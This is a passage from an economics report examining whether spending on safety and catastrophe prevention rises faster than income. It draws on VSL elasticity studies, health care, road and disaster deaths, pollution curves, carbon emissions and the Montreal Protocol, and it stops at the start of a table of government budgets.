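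Each method has known faults. In wage studies, poor data on workplace deaths make the pay premium look smaller than it is, and researchers and journals tend to discard low or negative results. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, found an average VSL of $15.6 million in wage studies outside the United States and $13.0 million inside it, even though the foreign workers earned about a third less. They think foreign researchers judged whether their results were believable by comparing them with American figures. In surveys, the amount people say they would pay does not rise in proportion to the cut in risk, so the calculated VSL is higher when the cut is smaller.

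### Estimates of the income elasticity

For years the standard estimate of the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) came from Viscusi and Aldy (2003). They reviewed more than 60 studies from ten countries and put it at about 0.5 to 0.6. Four earlier reviews had given averages between 0.46 and 1.66. When Viscusi and Aldy reran the earlier models on their own set of studies, the averages fell between 0.51 and 0.61, so most of the disagreement had come from which studies each reviewer included.

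Viscusi and Masterman later collected 953 estimates from 68 wage studies, 763 of them American and the rest from 13 other countries. They compared estimates within each study to reduce distortion from differences in method. After they corrected for discarded results, the elasticity was 0.52 in the United States and 1.10 elsewhere. The American figure has a wide 95 per cent confidence interval, from 0.06 to 0.97.

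The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, another chapter of the 2025 report, is the newest and largest review. It covers 3,870 estimates from 276 studies in 49 countries, published between 1970 and 2023 and based on both wages and surveys. With income measured as GDP per head, most of its models give an elasticity of 1.0 to 1.1. Survey data alone give 1.3 to 1.5 in the models with significant results, and market data alone give 0.7 to 1.35. Using only changes over time within each country raises the estimate to 1.6, but its confidence interval, from −1.5 to 4.8, is too wide to help settle the value of γ.

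Other economists have followed single countries over time. Costa and Kahn (2004), in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, used wages to estimate the American VSL at ten-year intervals, over a period when fatal accidents fell at an unprecedented rate. They found that the VSL rose 1.5 to 1.7 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in gross national product (a measure similar to GDP) per head. Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2022), in *Is Survival a Luxury Good?*, used 16 years of wage data from Taiwan. Between 1982 and 1997 the VSL there grew fivefold, while household earnings grew by 60 per cent. These raw figures imply an elasticity of between two and five, which would make survival an extreme luxury. Once the researchers allowed for workers' choice of job, the elasticity fell to between 0.65 and 0.91.

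An earlier section gave the elasticity of the value of life as γ + 1/v, where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The next table again uses v = 5, so γ is the elasticity minus 0.2. The last column relies on the large assumption that the elasticity stays the same over a tenfold rise in income.

| Evidence | Income elasticity of the VSL | Matching γ | VSL after income rises tenfold |
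|---|---|---|---|
| US wage studies (Viscusi and Masterman) | 0.52 | 0.3 | 3 times higher |
| Wage studies from ten countries (Viscusi and Aldy) | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 3 to 4 times |
| Taiwan, allowing for job choice (Hammitt and colleagues) | 0.65 to 0.91 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 4 to 8 times |
| 49 countries (OECD) | 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 10 to 13 times |
| Wage studies outside the US (Viscusi and Masterman) | 1.10 | 0.9 | 13 times |
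| US, 1940 to 1980 (Costa and Kahn) | 1.5 to 1.7 | 1.3 to 1.5 | 32 to 50 times |

Only Costa and Kahn's estimate gives a γ above 1, which the Kuznets models need if humanity is to have any chance of surviving indefinitely. It also just reaches about 1.3, the value at which safety takes a growing share of spending in Jones's fuller model. The OECD's figure implies that the value of life rises in proportion to income or slightly faster. At that rate, in the example of ten countries sharing a monitoring network, one country would value the network about as highly after tenfold growth as all ten together did before. At the American figure of 0.52, one country would value it only a third as highly as the ten did.

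### Why the studies disagree

A comparison over time picks up everything that changed along with income. In Taiwan, the average worker in the sample became five years older and gained two years of schooling, and the death rate at work fell by about half. In Chengdu, China, two similar surveys 11 years apart gave an elasticity of 3.0, the highest estimate from repeated surveys. Hammitt and his co-authors had to assume that people's preferences had stayed the same to attribute all of the increase to income. If residents had become more anxious about safety for other reasons, such as food scandals or better news reporting, the study would overstate the effect of wealth alone. Two identical surveys in the Czech Republic, five years apart, gave a much lower elasticity of 0.77.

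The elasticity also depends on how income is measured. The same fivefold rise in Taiwan's VSL implies an elasticity of about 3.4 using household earnings and about 1.8 using GDP per head, which grew two and a half times. Household earnings grew more slowly, partly because fewer members of each household had jobs. Costa and Kahn used national output per head, so their estimate might change if they used workers' take-home pay.

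Another difficulty is that people who value safety highly look for safe jobs, and economists observe the trade-off between pay and danger only at the jobs people chose. The range of jobs on offer changes as a country develops, so a rising premium for dangerous work may partly reflect that change. To deal with this, Hammitt and colleagues first estimated the link between pay and danger in each year and used it to calculate a VSL for every worker, then related those VSLs to household income and personal characteristics. But their basic wage equation expresses the reward for danger as a percentage of pay, so within any one year a worker's calculated VSL rises in proportion to her wage, regardless of how much she would really pay for safety.

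Comparing people at a single moment tends to understate the effect of income. Surveys in rich countries usually find that better-off respondents are willing to pay only a little more for safety, with elasticities between 0.1 and 0.4. The measured link is weakened because people report their incomes inaccurately and because one year's income is a poor guide to lifetime earnings. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, add that economic development gives workers more opportunities to trade pay for safety, an effect that a comparison within one year misses.

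Comparisons between countries mix the effect of income with those of law, culture and medical care. The OECD's recommended VSL for the European Union is $8.4 million, almost the same as the $8.5 million for the United States, even though American GDP per head is much higher. OECD economists also find that, at a given level of income, newer studies tend to give lower values than older ones. If people had come to value safety more over time, newer studies would tend to give higher values, although methods have also changed over the decades.

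The ideal study would follow the same people for decades and measure what they would pay for safety as they got richer, but nobody has such data. Estimates over time most resemble the AI scenario, in which whole societies become richer together, but they are also the most affected by causes other than wealth. Taken together, the estimates seem to best support a figure near 1, which puts γ slightly below the minimum the optimistic models require.

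One reason to distrust this reading is that the standard theory puts the elasticity above γ, and studies of how people handle financial risk put γ at a minimum of around 1, with many estimates above 5. On those figures, an elasticity of 0.5 is impossible. Hammitt and colleagues mention a possible explanation from Evans and Smith (2010). The elasticity can be lower than γ if people can change how many hours they work, or if working and consuming go together closely enough. If so, the value of life in a rich society would depend on how people work as well as on γ, and AI may change how people work more than it changes anything else.

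### Poor countries, rich countries and a single γ

Hammitt and Robinson were mainly interested in very poor countries, where almost nobody had measured the VSL. Governments and development banks usually take an American figure and scale it down for income, so the result depends on the elasticity they use. Suppose an American on $46,000 a year would pay $630 to lower her risk of dying by 1 in 10,000. If the elasticity is 0.5, someone on $1,900, the average in sub-Saharan Africa in 2007, would pay $130 for the same reduction, or 7 per cent of a year's income. Hammitt and Robinson find this implausible, because a person that poor needs the money for food and could buy cheaper ways to stay alive. At an elasticity of 1 the payment is $26, and at 1.5 it is about $5, or 0.3 per cent of income.

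They conclude that the elasticity is probably above 1 at low incomes but can't be far above it. At an elasticity of 2, the African VSL drops to $10,700, less than six years' income. That contradicts the theory behind the VSL, which holds that a life should be worth at least what the person would otherwise earn and spend.

Several studies suggest that the elasticity falls as people get richer. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2010) found an elasticity of about 2.2 among the lowest-paid American workers in their data and 1.2 among the highest-paid. Using surveys from around the world, Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, found about 1 for lower-income countries and 0.55 for higher-income ones. The pattern is uncertain, because Viscusi and Masterman found no significant effect when they tested directly in their wage data whether the elasticity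 changes with income, though only two of their 13 foreign countries, India and Pakistan, were not rich.

If the elasticity really is above 1 in poor countries and 0.5 in the United States, no single value of γ in the growth models' formula can explain both. In that formula the elasticity can fall as people get richer, but only towards γ or 1, whichever is larger, so an elasticity that starts above 1 never drops below it. Either the comparison between countries reflects something besides income, or γ is lower for richer people. The second possibility would weaken the luxury argument, because the societies that AI is likely to enrich first are already rich, and each further rise in income would make safety less of a luxury.

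Governments still have to choose an elasticity. When Hammitt and Robinson wrote, the Environmental Protection Agency's central figure was 0.4, the Department of Transportation used 0.55 and the Department of Homeland Security 0.47. If a government kept 0.4 in its rules while income rose tenfold, its official value of life would rise only 2.5 times, falling to a quarter of its current level relative to income. The OECD advises a figure of 1 in *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, with 0.5 as a check for rich countries and 1.5 for poorer ones.

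Official values also change for reasons other than income. New Zealand's transport agency raised its figure from NZ$5 million to NZ$12.5 million in one revision, after reviewing studies from other countries. With an income elasticity of 1, and incomes growing 2 per cent a year, the same increase would have taken 46 years.

### Health care

Even a good estimate of the VSL's elasticity doesn't show how much people spend on safety. Economists Nicholas Flores and Richard Carson illustrate the difference with a rich man who may buy proportionately more loaves of bread than his poorer brother without being willing to pay proportionately more for the same loaf. The largest body of evidence on spending is about health care.

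Health care has taken a growing share of income in nearly every rich country. On average, OECD countries spent about 5 per cent of GDP on it in 1970 and about 9 per cent just before Covid-19. Joseph Newhouse compared 13 developed countries in 1977 and found that income per head explained about nine-tenths of the differences in medical spending per head, with an elasticity between roughly 1.15 and 1.3. For decades his result was the main reason to call health care a luxury. Later economists had more years of data and better ways to separate the effect of income from that of trends rich countries share, such as new medical technology. Badi Baltagi and Francesco Moscone (2010) followed 20 OECD countries from 1971 to 2004 and found that health care is a necessity, with an elasticity well below the earlier figures.

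Thomas Getzen's *Health care is an individual necessity and a national luxury* (2000) offers one explanation for conflicting results. Within an insured population, rich and poor patients receive similar treatment because the insurer pays, so individual income hardly matters. A country has no outside insurer and has to decide how much care to fund. This distinction is relevant to catastrophes because countries also buy protection against them collectively.

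Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2013) estimated the income elasticity of 0.7 for hospital spending that Jones disputes. They avoided the problem of shared trends by using changes in oil prices. When oil prices rose in the 1970s, the parts of the American South with large oil reserves became richer than the parts without, for reasons unrelated to medicine. When prices collapsed in the 1980s, the difference shrank. The 95 per cent confidence interval reaches 1.1, so the study doesn't quite rule out that hospital care is a mild luxury.

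An income elasticity of 0.7 can't explain why health care's share of American income nearly tripled between 1950 and the mid-2000s. Real income per head also roughly tripled, and at that elasticity income growth alone would have lowered the share from 5.2 to 3.7 per cent. For income to explain the whole increase, the elasticity would have to be about 2. Hall and Jones's model requires a value of roughly that size, but no study that isolates the effect of income has found one as high.

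Jones's objection that the oil booms were too local to change health insurance also applies to medical research. A boom in Texas does not lead drug companies to develop new treatments, but rising incomes across all rich countries probably do. Those treatments then raise health spending everywhere. If AI made the whole world richer, spending would rise in this way, but AI might also make drugs less expensive to develop. Higher incomes and lower development costs would then both affect spending.

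### Deaths on the road

Unlike spending figures, road deaths measure the danger people face. *Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth* (2005), by Elizabeth Kopits and Maureen Cropper, studied 88 countries from 1963 to 1999. It found that road deaths per person rise with income at first, peak at an income of about $8,600 per person in 1985 international dollars, and then fall.

Road deaths per person rise and then fall as countries get richer because two changes work against each other. Deaths per person equal vehicles per person multiplied by deaths per vehicle. As countries develop, more people buy cars and motorcycles, but deaths per vehicle fall because roads, vehicles and drivers improve. If vehicles per person double while deaths per vehicle fall by 30 per cent, deaths per person rise by 40 per cent. Once most households own a vehicle, vehicles per person might grow by only 10 per cent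 while deaths per vehicle fall by another 30 per cent, and deaths per person then fall by 23 per cent. The initial rise in danger therefore comes from what people buy with their new income, much as in the Kuznets models of catastrophe.

Kopits and Cropper used the curve to forecast that road deaths would grow by about 66 per cent worldwide between 2000 and 2020, and by 147 per cent in India. The World Health Organization estimated about 1.2 million deaths a year at the start of that period and 1.19 million in 2021. Its methods have changed, so the comparison is loose, but deaths seem to have grown far less than forecast even though the world got richer and bought many more vehicles. Poorer countries apparently became safer at lower incomes than richer countries had. They could copy the seat belts, helmet laws and safer cars that richer countries had already paid to develop, which would lower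 the turning point without any change in what their people would pay for safety.

Teik Hua Law, Robert Noland and Andrew Evans (2011) re-examined the curve with data from 60 countries between 1972 and 2004. They also found a rise and fall, and linked the fall to road-safety laws, better medical care and better political institutions. Richer countries tend to do better on all three, so economists can't easily tell how much of the fall would come from income alone.

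Among rich countries, income explains little of the difference in road deaths. Americans are considerably richer on average than people in Britain or Japan, yet they are more than four times as likely to die on the road. They drive more, and their governments have chosen different rules on speed, street design and vehicle size. A country that passes the turning point can spend its wealth on safer roads, but also on longer journeys and heavier cars.

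### Deaths in floods, storms and earthquakes

Natural disasters are closer to catastrophes, since they are rare in any one place, kill many people at once and call for shared protection such as sea walls, warning systems and enforced building codes. Matthew Kahn, in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), compared annual deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones, but far fewer of their people died. By his estimate, if income per head in a country of 100 million people rose from $2,000 to $14,000, annual deaths would fall from 944 to 180. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

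In Kahn's example, income rises sevenfold and deaths fall to about a fifth, so each 1 per cent of extra income goes with roughly 0.85 per cent fewer deaths. His estimate does not include what the country spent to reduce deaths, which could have been a smaller share of its income than before.

Derek Kellenberg and Ahmed Mobarak found in *Does Rising Income Increase or Decrease Damage Risk from Natural Disasters?* (2008) that the danger from some disasters rises with income and then falls, with turning points at $5,044 per head for floods, $3,360 for landslides and $4,688 for windstorms. People with a little more money may move to a coastal city or a flood plain where the jobs are, and accept the danger because the extra income matters more to them. The paper found no such curve for earthquakes or extreme temperatures, where people's choice of where to live affects their exposure less.

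Susana Ferreira, Kirk Hamilton and Jeffrey Vincent (2013) weakened the case further with a re-estimate based on 2,171 large floods in 92 countries between 1985 and 2008. The link between income and fewer deaths in a given flood disappeared once they allowed for lasting differences between countries, such as terrain and climate. Income still affected deaths indirectly, through how often floods happened and how big they were, but this effect reduced deaths only in poorer countries.

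Bangladesh sharply reduced its cyclone deaths while it was still poor. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people there, and another in 1991 killed about 140,000. By 2007, the country had spent decades building shelters and organising volunteers to spread warnings, and a storm of similar strength that year killed several thousand. Economic growth paid for only part of the improvement. Satellite forecasts, foreign aid and the memory of earlier disasters also contributed, so comparing death tolls with GDP would overstate the effect of wealth.

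### From familiar dangers to unfamiliar ones

All these choices concern dangers that people can learn about from experience. Hammitt and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the actual death rate in each Taiwanese industry with the rate a worker could have predicted from the previous two years. The VSL hardly changed, because past deaths explained about three-quarters of the variation in later ones. A worker who moves to a safer factory therefore has a fair idea of how much safer she will be. There is no such record for human extinction, and the people who pay to prevent it may never find out whether their money made a difference.

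The worker also keeps the benefit of the safety she buys, whereas protection against catastrophes is shared. Sea walls are more like catastrophe protection because they protect everyone behind them, but those people live in the same place, vote in the same elections and see the water rise every few years. The disaster studies are therefore some evidence that local communities can overcome free-riding as they get richer, but they offer little guidance on whether two hundred governments would do so for a danger that none of them has experienced.

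The OECD's review compares the VSL across types of danger. The VSL for human-caused disasters such as nuclear accidents is $2.0 million higher than for accidents at work, but the confidence interval runs from $4.5 million lower to $8.6 million higher. For contagious diseases it is $2.6 million lower than for accidents at work, with an interval from $7.8 million lower to $2.5 million higher. Both intervals include zero, so this evidence doesn't show whether people would pay more or less to avoid dying in a catastrophe than in an ordinary accident, or how any difference changes with income.

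Protection against catastrophes could be a luxury even if ordinary safety is not. People may attend to remote dangers only after they have dealt with the ones that kill people around them. Spending on preventing catastrophes could then start only above a certain income and grow much faster than income after that. Jones's model has such a threshold when the risk from AI is only 0.1 per cent. Wage studies and road-death curves could not detect it, because it lies well above the incomes in their data.

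## Pollution and income: the evidence for the environmental Kuznets curve

The environmental Kuznets curve is the claim that pollution first rises and then falls as income grows. Growth economists modelled the existential risk Kuznets curve on it, and the evidence on pollution is the best available test of the existential risk curve. Nobody has observed the income at which people start paying to prevent extinction, but economists can observe when richer societies started paying for cleaner air and water. Clean air is a public good, as is protection against catastrophes, and governments have measured pollution for decades in countries at very different incomes.

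The environmental Kuznets curve supports the luxury argument only if pollution falls because richer people want less of it. *Are Environmental Kuznets Curves Misleading Us*, a paper from the 1990s, gives this as one of two main explanations. On this view, the environment is a luxury good, and people in poor countries are unwilling to give up consumption for it. But pollution could also fall because economies move from heavy industry to services, which pollute less whether or not people want a cleaner environment.

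### Grossman and Krueger's turning points

Grossman and Krueger (1995), in *Economic Growth and the Environment*, related income per head to air pollution in cities and to oxygen levels, faecal contamination and heavy metals in rivers. They first studied the question in 1991, when critics of the North American Free Trade Agreement argued that growth would damage Mexico's environment. Their air readings came from a monitoring network that the World Health Organization and the United Nations started in the 1970s. For sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil that irritates the lungs, they had 1,352 yearly readings from 77 cities in 42 countries between 1977 and 1988.

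They fitted an equation of this form:

pollution = a₁G + a₂G² + a₃G³ + b₁L + b₂L² + b₃L³ + other factors

Here G is a country's income per head in the year of the reading, and L is its average income per head over the previous three years. The squares and cubes let the curve bend twice. The other factors include the calendar year, population density and the monitor's location, such as an industrial district or the coast. Economists call this a reduced-form method because it links pollution directly to income without explaining why the two move together.

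Grossman and Krueger found no evidence that the environment gets steadily worse as countries grow. Most kinds of pollution rose at first and then fell, and most turning points came at incomes below $8,000 per head in 1985 dollars, or very roughly $24,000 in today's money.

*Reexamining the Empirical Evidence for an Environmental Kuznets Curve* (Harbaugh, Levinson and Wilson, 2002) reproduced the sulphur dioxide estimate exactly from the original data. Sulphur dioxide peaks at an income of about $4,000 and smoke at about $6,000, while total suspended particulates (airborne dust and soot) fall as income rises, at every income level. The sulphur dioxide curve turns upward again at about $13,500, though people who cite it as proof that growth cleans the air seldom mention this.

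Even in the original estimate, a country's own income accounts for only part of the improvement. At $10,000 per head, growth of 2 per cent a year is associated with an annual fall in sulphur dioxide of about 1.1 micrograms per cubic metre. The estimate also includes a fall of 1.4 micrograms each year regardless of income. In this example, more than half of the yearly improvement therefore came from changes over time that affected all countries, perhaps including cleaner fuels, better equipment and stricter rules.

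### Why the curve keeps changing shape

Harbaugh and his co-authors then repeated the analysis with better data. The agencies that kept the records had corrected many readings and added years and cities. For the 485 sulphur dioxide readings that the researchers could match most confidently, the correlation between old and new values was only 0.75. Of the 488 original smoke readings, 76 were duplicates.

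| Data and method | Sulphur dioxide as income per head grows (1985 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Original data | rises to $4,000, falls to $13,500, then rises |
| Same cities and years, corrected data | falls to $7,100, rises to $13,700, then falls |
| All cities and years, 1971 to 1992 | falls to $9,100, then rises across the rest of the data |
| All data, comparing each monitor only with itself and allowing for trade and democracy | falls to $10,900, then rises |
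| As above, using the logarithm of pollution | rises to $3,100, falls to $12,800, then rises |
| As above without the logarithm, only at incomes above $8,000 | rises throughout |

Economic theory gives little reason to prefer one of these versions over another. The margins of error are so wide that a steady rise, a steady fall, a U and an upside-down U would all fit the data. For smoke and particulates, the versions that compare each monitor with itself over time give an upside-down U, but the income at which pollution peaks varies widely between them.

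The last row of the table looks wrong, since sulphur dioxide pollution in North America fell over these decades while incomes rose. The researchers attribute the result to how their equation treats time. Pollution in the United States and Canada fell quickly at first and then more slowly, but the equation allows only for a straight-line trend. The income terms pick up the difference, so income appears to raise pollution. In a study that found the expected curve, the same problem could have made income appear to lower pollution.

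David Stern, an economist at the Australian National University, has criticised the curve for two decades, including in *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years* (2015). The confusion between time and income is part of a wider statistical problem. Incomes and emissions both drift for decades, and two drifting series can look closely related even if neither affects the other. Squaring and cubing income makes the standard tests even less reliable. Countries also share shocks such as oil crises, so 40 countries provide fewer than 40 independent observations. A re-estimate for carbon dioxide that allowed for shared shocks and the effects of squaring income found no upside-down U.

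Chow and Li (2014) disagree. In *Environmental Kuznets Curve*, they use a simple test designed to avoid the statistical problems, and they say it conclusively confirms the curve for carbon dioxide. But emissions could follow the curve and still peak at an income that no country has reached, which would give little reason to expect growth to reduce them this century.

Another objection is that rich countries may have moved their dirty production abroad. Suppose a country emits 100 units of a pollutant, 20 of them from making steel for its own use, then closes its steelworks and imports the steel. Its recorded emissions fall to 80. If the foreign steelworks emits 30 units to make the same steel, world emissions rise by 10. For a local pollutant, the move still protects the people who lived near the old works, so their demand for clean air has had a real effect. But the move protects no one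 from a pollutant that harms everyone equally, and the last country to get rich will have no poorer country to move its production to.

Stern (2004) gives weight to evidence from Dasgupta and others that changed economists' view of the curve, including signs that poorer countries were controlling pollution earlier than it predicts. He also discusses an alternative method that splits changes in emissions into the parts due to more output, a different mix of industries, cleaner fuels and better techniques. This method is more relevant to the luxury argument, because only some of these changes happen because people want a cleaner environment.

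The evidence still supports a modest but useful claim, that pollution doesn't have to rise with income. Harbaugh and colleagues credit Grossman and Krueger with documenting this first. Proving it only requires showing that some pollutants fell in some countries as those countries grew, and other economists have shown this for American air. In their own data, however, Harbaugh and his co-authors find no support for claims that growth makes the air cleaner or dirtier.

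### Smoke and sulphur, where the victims are neighbours

Coal smoke quickly harms the people who live near its source. In December 1952 it settled over London for five days and killed several thousand people, and Parliament passed a Clean Air Act in 1956. Londoners had complained about coal smoke since the seventeenth century, when they were far poorer, so the timing fits the argument that safety is a luxury good. But the disaster had also just shown how deadly smoke could be, and gas and electricity gave households other ways to heat their homes.

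American emissions of sulphur dioxide have fallen by more than 90 per cent since 1970, while the economy has more than quadrupled. Federal regulation is the obvious cause, but its share of the decline is hard to establish. The economist Michael Greenstone compared counties under strict and looser federal rules and could not rule out that the strict rules had made no difference to sulphur dioxide. His comparison leaves out some of the law's effects, such as those of the later limit on total emissions from power stations. Cheap low-sulphur coal and natural gas also reduced emissions, and power companies would have bought some of both without any rule.

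China's sulphur dioxide emissions peaked around 2007 and then fell by roughly three-quarters in about a decade, at incomes far below the American level of 1970. The government set targets, and power stations fitted scrubbers, which remove sulphur from exhaust gas. Richer countries had already paid to develop scrubbers, so, as with seat belts and road deaths, a later country could buy the protection at a lower income than an earlier one.

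Political institutions may also matter separately from income. Harbaugh and his co-authors find that, at the same income, a one-point rise on a ten-point democracy scale is associated with about 3 micrograms per cubic metre less sulphur dioxide, compared with an average reading of 49. People in a democracy can vote against bad air, but China's cuts came without elections, so governments can have other reasons to act.

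If people respond to harms they can see, visible pollution should start to fall at lower incomes than invisible pollution. The estimates fit this loosely. Particulates never rise with income, and smoke peaks at an income of about $6,000, while lead, which is invisible in the air, peaks at about $14,300. But nitrogen oxides, which are also mostly invisible, peak at about $5,400, and the samples for these gases and for lead are small. The ranking of local pollutants is therefore weak evidence that visibility matters, but the contrast between local and global pollution is much larger.

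### Carbon dioxide, where the victims are everyone

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever it is emitted, and most of the harm falls on other countries and later decades, so free-riding is a worse problem than it is for smoke. Global emissions from fossil fuels have grown with the economy, from about 9 billion tonnes in 1960 to about 38 billion now.

CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, shows that global carbon emissions fell by 3.3 per cent as the Soviet Union broke up, 1.5 per cent in the financial crisis and 5.7 per cent in the Covid-19 pandemic. In each case the world, or a large part of it, was getting poorer, and emissions then started rising again.

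The Global Carbon Project, an international group of climate scientists, expects fossil emissions to fall again this year, by 0.4 per cent to 38.2 billion tonnes (*Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, 2026). Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent. In an interview for We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026), Pierre Friedlingstein, who leads the work, attributes about half of the expected fall to the war in Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and raised the price of oil. His colleague Corinne Le Quéré told reporters that emissions will probably rebound when the tension ends (Gulf News, *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables*, 2026).

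Some countries have done better than the world as a whole. CSIRO counts 40 economies that significantly cut fossil emissions while growing between 2016 and 2025, up from 22 in the previous decade. Together they produce 26 per cent of the world's fossil emissions. If they all cut by 3 per cent a year, the rest would have to keep their emissions growth below about 1 per cent a year for the global total to fall. India's emissions are on course to grow by 4.4 per cent this year.

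The shift of dirty production abroad does not explain all of this. *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025), from ECIU, a British think tank that argues for climate action, assigns the emissions from making a product to the country that consumes it. By this measure, 43 countries cut emissions while their economies grew between 2015 and 2023, compared with 32 in the decade before the 2015 Paris climate agreement. This count has grown more slowly than CSIRO's, though the two use different years and criteria.

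ECIU also reports that 92 per cent of the world economy has "decoupled" growth from emissions. That figure includes countries whose emissions are still rising, but more slowly than their output. By the same definition, catastrophic risk would be decoupled from growth if the hazard rate rose by 50 per cent while incomes doubled.

Rich countries also do not consistently lead in cutting emissions. The International Energy Agency found that emissions in 2025 grew faster in advanced economies than in emerging ones, for the first time since the 1990s. In the United States, power companies went back to coal because of cold weather and expensive natural gas. Strong and growing demand for a stable climate should have prevented that switch.

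Cheaper technology accounts for much of the slowdown in emissions growth. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles will avoid about 500 million tonnes of additional emissions in 2026, according to the Global Carbon Project's researchers, offsetting about two-thirds of the growth that rising energy demand would otherwise cause. Half of the emissions avoided by renewable energy and electric vehicles are in China, a middle-income country. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, estimate that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes in 2025 and that emissions from power stations fell by 0.9 per cent. Total emissions still rose by 0.7 per cent.

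Wealth helped make the technology cheap. Solar panels were expensive when Germany and other rich countries began to subsidise them, and German households paid much of the cost through their electricity bills. The panels then became cheap enough for poorer countries to buy whether or not they cared about the climate. Rich buyers who pay for early, expensive versions of a protective technology can therefore reduce a global danger even if they never pay for the whole solution.

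Fast growth would make it harder to cut emissions. The world economy grew by about 3.1 per cent in 2025 and emissions from burning fuel by about 0.5 per cent, so emissions per dollar of output fell by about 2.5 per cent. Keeping emissions level would have required a fall of 3 per cent. If AI raised world growth to 15 per cent a year, emissions per dollar would have to fall by 13 per cent a year to keep emissions level. AI might help to invent cleaner technology fast enough to achieve this, but the extra wealth would not do so by itself.

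Carbon dioxide also accumulates, so the danger keeps growing after emissions peak. This year's emissions, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use, total a record 43.3 billion tonnes. The world can emit only 150 billion tonnes more and still have an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. If fossil emissions fell steadily by 0.4 per cent a year, they would take about 170 years to halve. The hazard rate falls about as slowly in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation at 2 per cent growth.

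### The Montreal Protocol

Ozone-depleting gases are the exception among global pollutants because governments did not neglect them. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, fire extinguishers and spray cans. The gases drift into the upper atmosphere and thin the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. The harm was global, invisible and decades away, so distance from the victims does not fully explain which pollutants governments neglect.

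Countries agreed on a framework treaty to protect the ozone layer in Vienna in 1985 and on binding limits in Montreal in 1987. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) estimates that countries have phased out 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026), a Hungarian news report. At its worst in 2025, the Antarctic ozone hole was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010 (WMO, 2026). Natural variation explains part of the difference between single years. Deutschlandfunk's *Ozonloch über der Antarktis so klein wie selten* (2026) reports that WMO's head, Celeste Saulo, expects a full recovery within decades and credits the Montreal Protocol.

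Growing wealth explains little of the timing of CFC controls. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. Between then and 1987, American income per head grew by roughly 30 per cent. Even if the income elasticity of the value of life were 2, higher than nearly all the estimates in the last section, that growth would have made people value the lives at stake only about 1.7 times as much. Yet American policy moved from almost no controls to support for a worldwide treaty. The evidence, including the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985, and the prospect of substitutes had changed much more than income.

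American wealth was not decisive either. In the late 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency put the cost of complying with the Montreal Protocol at around $20 billion and the benefit to Americans, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, at more than $3 trillion. Even if no other country had cut its CFCs, the benefit would have exceeded $1 trillion, at least 50 times the cost. If the value of those lives rises in proportion to income and the cost stays the same, the cuts would have been worthwhile for a country with a fiftieth of America's income. These estimates are rough and extend more than a century ahead, but a tenfold error would not change the conclusion.

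The treaty gave countries with less to gain reasons to join. Members agreed to stop trading in the controlled substances with countries that stayed out. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to cover their additional costs. China and India joined soon after the fund was created. Wealth helped because rich countries had to be able to pay into the fund, but it has cost them only a few billion dollars in more than three decades. It also helped that a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could expect to sell the replacements.

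### From pollution to catastrophe

Historically, local, visible harm has tended to fall earlier in a country's development than global, delayed harm. But CFC emissions, whose harm was global, fell quickly because substitutes were cheap and the largest users benefited from cutting their use even if others did not. The cost of the remedy matters at least as much as how distant the victims are, and income growth does not determine that cost.

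Some protection against catastrophes may be like protecting the ozone layer, in that a country can gain from it even when acting alone. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the United States would gain from buying their prevention package alone, though by a smaller margin than for CFCs. But scientists could measure the ozone damage over Antarctica before many people had died from it, and an engineered pandemic might come without such warning.

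Other measures look more like cutting carbon dioxide. Holding back a profitable but dangerous technology costs a lot, helps mainly other countries and has no cheap substitute. Dangerous work can also move abroad, as steelworks do. If one rich country banned risky virus experiments and they continued elsewhere under weaker rules, its citizens would be hardly any safer, because a new virus would still reach them.

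The largest difference between pollution and catastrophic risk is that societies can learn from the harm pollution does. A city that tolerates smoke while it is poor loses many lives, but it can clean its air later, and every bad winter gives voters and officials another reason to do so. They can then check whether the remedy worked. Survivors can also learn from some catastrophes, such as pandemics, though these recur perhaps only once in a century, and an extinction would leave no survivors to learn from it.

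The comparison is also biased towards optimism. Economists can draw the falling half of a pollution curve because every country in their data survived the rising half. With an existential risk, a society would have to survive the rising half before its wealth could reduce the danger, and it would have to start paying for protection based on forecasts alone. The pollution record contains almost no examples of rising income by itself leading countries to act on forecasts. Even with CFCs, which scientists had warned about years ahead, governments agreed to binding limits only after they had measurements.

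## Government budgets for preventing catastrophes as countries grew richer

Governments publish much of what they spend on preventing catastrophes, and those budgets are a more direct test of the luxury argument than pollution is. If protection against catastrophes is a luxury, the share of GDP that governments spend on it should rise as their countries get richer.

### Six budgets as a share of GDP

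The table compares an early budget with a recent one for six programmes. The American figures are federal budgets and requests, except in the last row, which uses the Congressional Budget Office's ten-year projections. The World Health Organization (WHO) row uses world GDP and the others use American GDP. Spending $100 per million dollars of GDP is 0.01 per cent.

| Programme | Earlier budget | Later budget | Earlier, per $1 million of GDP | Later, per $1 million of GDP |
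|---|---|---|---|---|
| US grants to states for public-health emergencies | about $900 million (2002) | $735 million (2024) | $82 | $25 |
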